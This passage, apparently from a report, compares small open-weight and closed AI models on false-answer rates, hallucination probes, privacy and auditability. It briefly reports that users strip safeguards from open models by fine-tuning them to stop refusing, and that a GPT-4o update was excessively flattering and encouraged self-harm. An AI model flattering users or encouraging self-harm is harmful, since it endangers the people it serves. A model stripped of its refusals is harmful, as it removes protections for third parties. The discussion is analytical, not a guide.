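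*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists broader benefits of open weights, including more open research, more testing and less concentrated power. It notes that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Such research may make all models safer in the long run, but that doesn't necessarily mean that someone using an open model today will get fewer false answers.

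In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject the choice between open and closed models. They propose that developers use evidence about each model's risks to decide how openly to release it. On factual errors, though, benchmark results provide the most direct objection to the smaller model.

### How often current models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark by Jackson, Keating, Cameron and Hill-Smith of the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers closed models and both small and large open ones. It tests what a model can recall and whether the model declines to answer when it can't recall the answer. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, science, health, law and software engineering. In October 2026, the company released version 1.1 without the questions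 that had become too easy.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 falsely, and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of all questions got a false answer. The share of all questions answered falsely is therefore

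(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions falsely. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is *a*, then *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, so it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% falsely.

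The same conversion works for the open models, using the scores on Artificial Analysis' pages *Gemma 4 31B* (a Google model) and *Inkling Small* (from the start-up Thinking Machines). The table also includes version 1 results for Alibaba's smallest recent models, from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), and for Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The last column leaves out questions that a model declined or answered only in part. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

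| Model | Weights | Version | Correct | False | Declined or partial | False, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 1.1 | 20% | 68% | 12% | 77% |
| Inkling Small (266 billion parameters) | Open | 1.1 | 31% | 44% | 26% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Open | 1 | 13% | 70% | 17% | 84% |
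| Qwen3.5 9B | Open | 1 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | Open | 1 | 46% | 28% | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |

Gemma 4 31B gave more than three false answers for every correct one, while Gemini 4 Carbon gave about one false answer for every 13 correct ones. The questions are hard, so all of the models would be wrong less often in ordinary use.

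Small models have caught up much less on facts than on other skills. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its medium and low reasoning settings on a general index of ability. But on the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience, they had net scores of −42 and −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5 at either setting. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis attributes the difference to size, because more parameters can hold more facts, and doubts that longer reasoning alone can close the gap.

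### Declining is partly a choice of prompt

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, in a September 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It presumably declined to answer almost every question it didn't know the answer to, which for a model of that size would be most of the benchmark.

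The rate can also rise while a model improves. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate rose from 39% for Kimi K2.6 to 51% for Kimi K3, and called this a regression. But accuracy also rose, from 33% to 46%, so the rate was calculated over fewer questions. The share of all questions answered falsely rose only slightly, from about 26% to 28%.

How often a model declines to answer also depends on the prompt. *SimpleQA Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes tests on 1,000 short factual questions. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI then added a short instruction saying that wrong guesses carried no penalty. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Users of closed models can therefore change how often a model answers without seeing its activations.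 The experiment only encouraged guessing, so it doesn't show how many false answers the opposite instruction would prevent.

Developers can also make closed models better at declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Customers got this improvement by switching models.

### The gap with search

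Search should help a small model more than a large one, because the small model has more missing facts to look up. OpenAI's 2025 tests of the GPT-5 family fit this. When the models wrote biographies without search, 3.7% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were false, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, the smallest version. With search, the rates were 1.0% and 2.1%. The gap shrank from 4.1 percentage points to 1.1, but the smallest model still made about twice as many errors per claim. GPT-5-thinking-mini, the middle version, did as well as the largest one in both tests.

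Stronger models may also make better use of search results. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the part of its FACTS benchmark that allows search, and 35% fewer on the part that tests memory. If search made models equally accurate, the improvement should have been smaller with search than without it.

All of these models are closed, so the results are only a rough guide to small open ones. They suggest that a company loses less by choosing a small model if it can supply good documents, and that it should measure the remaining gap with search switched on.

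### The break-even calculation

Suppose a small open-weight model answers 40% of a company's questions falsely. Its probe catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones, and the company withholds everything the probe flags. Out of 100 questions:

| | Correct | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the model writes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Answers the company withholds | 12 | 32 | 44 |
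| Answers the company delivers | 48 | 8 | 56 |

The company delivers 56 answers, of which 8 (14%) are false. A closed model that errs on 10% of the same questions does better without a detector. It delivers 90 correct answers and 10 false ones, so a smaller share of its answers is false and users get almost twice as many correct ones.

To find how good the probe would have to be, let *e* be the small model's error rate, *c* the closed model's error rate, *r* the share of errors the probe catches, and *f* the share of correct answers it wrongly flags. The share of false answers among those delivered is

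*e*(1 − *r*) / [*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

Setting this equal to *c* and solving for *r* gives

*r* = 1 − (1 − *f*) × [*c*/(1 − *c*)] / [*e*/(1 − *e*)].

In the example, *c*/(1 − *c*) is 1/9 and *e*/(1 − *e*) is 2/3, so the first is one-sixth of the second. The probe therefore has to catch about 87% of the errors (1 − 0.8/6). Even then, the company would deliver only 53 answers, 48 of them correct.

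The share of errors the probe must catch changes quickly with the gap between the two models. This table shows that share if the probe wrongly flags 20% of correct answers.

| Small model's error rate | Closed model errs on 5% | Closed model errs on 10% | Closed model errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 79% | 53% |
| 40% | 94% | 87% | 70% |
| 60% | 97% | 94% | 87% |

In the example, the small model withholds 44 answers per 100 questions and delivers 8 false ones, while the closed model delivers 10 false ones. That difference is not a good reason to choose the small model, even if a false answer does far more harm than no answer, because the company could also cut the closed model's false answers to 8 by discarding a fifth of its answers at random. The closed model would still deliver 72 correct answers, 50% more than the small model's 48.

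The closed model can have a detector too. Suppose the company compares several samples of each answer, and this catches half of the closed model's errors but wrongly flags 20% of its correct answers. The closed model then delivers 72 correct answers and 5 false ones, so 6.5% of the delivered answers are false. To match this, the small model's probe would have to catch 92% of errors.

The result is much the same if people check the flagged answers. Perfect checking of the small model's 44 flagged answers would remove 32 errors and leave 8. Checking 20 of the closed model's answers at random would, on average, find 2 of its 10 errors and also leave 8.

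The gaps on AA-Omniscience are larger than the one in the example. With a probe that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers, Gemma 4 31B would deliver about 16 correct and 14 false answers per 100 questions. The probe would have to catch 92% of Gemma's errors to bring its share of false answers down to that of Claude Fable 5.1, and 98% to match Gemini 4 Carbon. For Inkling Small, the figures are 82% and 96%.

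### The probe in the user's own domain

The calculation is just as sensitive to the probe's quality. Here the small model still errs on 40% of questions, and the probe still flags 20% of the model's correct answers.

| Errors the probe catches | Answers delivered per 100 questions | False share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 4% |
| 87% | 53 | 10% |
| 80% | 56 | 14% |
| 55% | 66 | 27% |
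| 20% | 80 | 40% |

Published results are mostly in the lower half of this table. SAPLMA, the best probe in OpenHalDet, had an average AUROC of 0.755. If the scores of true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC catches about 55% of errors at this false-alarm rate. The last row shows a probe no better than guessing, and some probes get that bad when a company uses them on a different kind of question.

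Better probes also fall short of the break-even point in this example. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with LoRA on Llama 3.3 70B. It caught 72% of false names, dates and citations and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. If a probe did equally well on whole answers from a model that errs on 40% of questions, 17% of the delivered answers would be false.

A company also has to measure how well its probe catches errors, and a small test isn't precise enough. If the company labels 250 answers and 40% are false, it has 100 errors to test the probe on. A measured catch rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 8 points at 95% confidence, so the true rate could be above or below the 87% the company needs. With 1,000 labelled answers, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

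Those labelled answers would also measure both models' error rates, and general rankings are no substitute for measuring them. In the original AA-Omniscience results, models from three companies led in the six subject areas, and Jackson and colleagues advised users to choose a model for their own purpose. A company that handles tax questions could find that the gap between the two models is much smaller than the overall scores suggest, or larger.

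### Fixed versions and repeatable audits

A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so tests of its error rate and the probe trained on it remain valid as long as users keep asking similar questions. A closed model's provider can change it without the customer's control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. Until OpenAI reversed the update, customers who had tested the earlier version were using a different model. The episode also shows an advantage of closed models, because OpenAI could undo the change for everyone at once.

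Sometimes a closed product isn't a single model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions in its place. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the API refused prompts that triggered Anthropic's safety checks. Evaluators could send a refused prompt on to Opus 4.8 or count the refusal as a failure. Some wanted to measure Fable 5 alone and others what customers would get, so two careful evaluators could publish different scores under the same product name.

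With an open-weight model, an auditor can publish the exact version, prompts and settings, and anyone with the hardware can repeat the test. They can also check a claimed probe result, which outsiders can't do for GPT-6 or Claude. A regulator or court may prefer a measurement that others can repeat to a lower error rate that rests on the provider's word. Repeatability makes a small model's reported error rate easier to trust, but that rate may still be high.

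### Private data

A clinic or law firm may be unable to send its files to an outside company, but it can run a small model on its own machines. According to Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5 9B needs roughly 6 gigabytes of memory when compressed to four bits per parameter, which a laptop can hold. Gemma 4 31B fits uncompressed on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Privacy is reason enough to use the small model, even without a probe. With the closed model ruled out, the probe only has to improve on the small model alone. In the example, it cuts the false share from 40% to 14%, a large gain even though it doesn't match the closed model. The clinic should train the probe on the compressed version it will use, because compression changes the activations.

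### Safeguards that users can remove

Open weights create risks that counting false answers doesn't measure. A provider can filter a closed model's inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Anyone who has the weights can switch off such filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests it was trained to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Developers can't recall a release either. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads, and copies would keep working if OpenAI withdrew it. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for their own work, and that standard tests often miss the damage. These risks fall mostly on people other than those running the model, so they bear more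 on whether a developer should release a strong model than on whether a company should use a small one that is already public.

### Narrow tasks

But an ordinary probe can make up the difference when the small model is nearly as accurate as the closed one. If the small model gets 12% of a company's questions wrong and the closed model 10%, a probe that wrongly flags 20% of correct answers needs to catch only 35% of errors for the small model's unflagged answers to be as accurate as the closed model's answers.

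Such tasks are more likely to rely on supplied text than on recall. Gemma 4 31B answered only 20% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, but it scored 70% on AA-LCR, which requires finding and combining information in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap in scores doesn't measure exactly how much the documents helped. Sorting support tickets or copying dates from contracts requires even less stored knowledge. A company with one such task can also train the probe on that task, which avoids having to apply the probe to unfamiliar questions.

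Giving a small model the relevant documents doesn't make it reliable for every kind of professional work. Artificial Analysis gives Gemma 4 31B a score of 6% on GDP.pdf, which tests detailed reasoning about long professional documents and requires an answer to meet every criterion. Inkling Small scored zero on a set of legal assignments in which work with a material hallucination gets no credit. A company would have to test a small model on complete examples of its own work before choosing it, since a good score on finding facts in documents is weak evidence that the model can write a sound legal memo.

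### Large open-weight models

Another option is a model that is both strong and inspectable. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights within the month. According to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, it would be the largest known open-weight model, and it ranked third among all models on Artificial Analysis's general index.

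Kimi K3's factual error rate is also much closer to those of closed models. On version 1 of AA-Omniscience, 37% of its full answers were false, compared with 26% of Claude Fable 5.1's (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With a probe that wrongly flags 20% of correct answers, Kimi K3 would match Claude's rate if the probe caught 53% of its errors, slightly less than the 55% estimated for SAPLMA, the best probe in OpenHalDet. Users would still get fewer correct answers from Kimi K3, about 37 per 100 questions compared with 67 from Claude. Some closed models would also be harder to match, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, which gives false answers much less often than Claude does.

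Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 H100 chips. Even at four bits per parameter, they would need 18. Most companies would rent access from a host rather than run the model themselves. An ordinary hosting service returns only text, so they couldn't read activations unless the host agreed to run their probe. A company that can't afford the hardware may have no more access to Kimi K3's internals than to Claude's, although a university or a government laboratory could inspect Kimi K3 and publish what it found.
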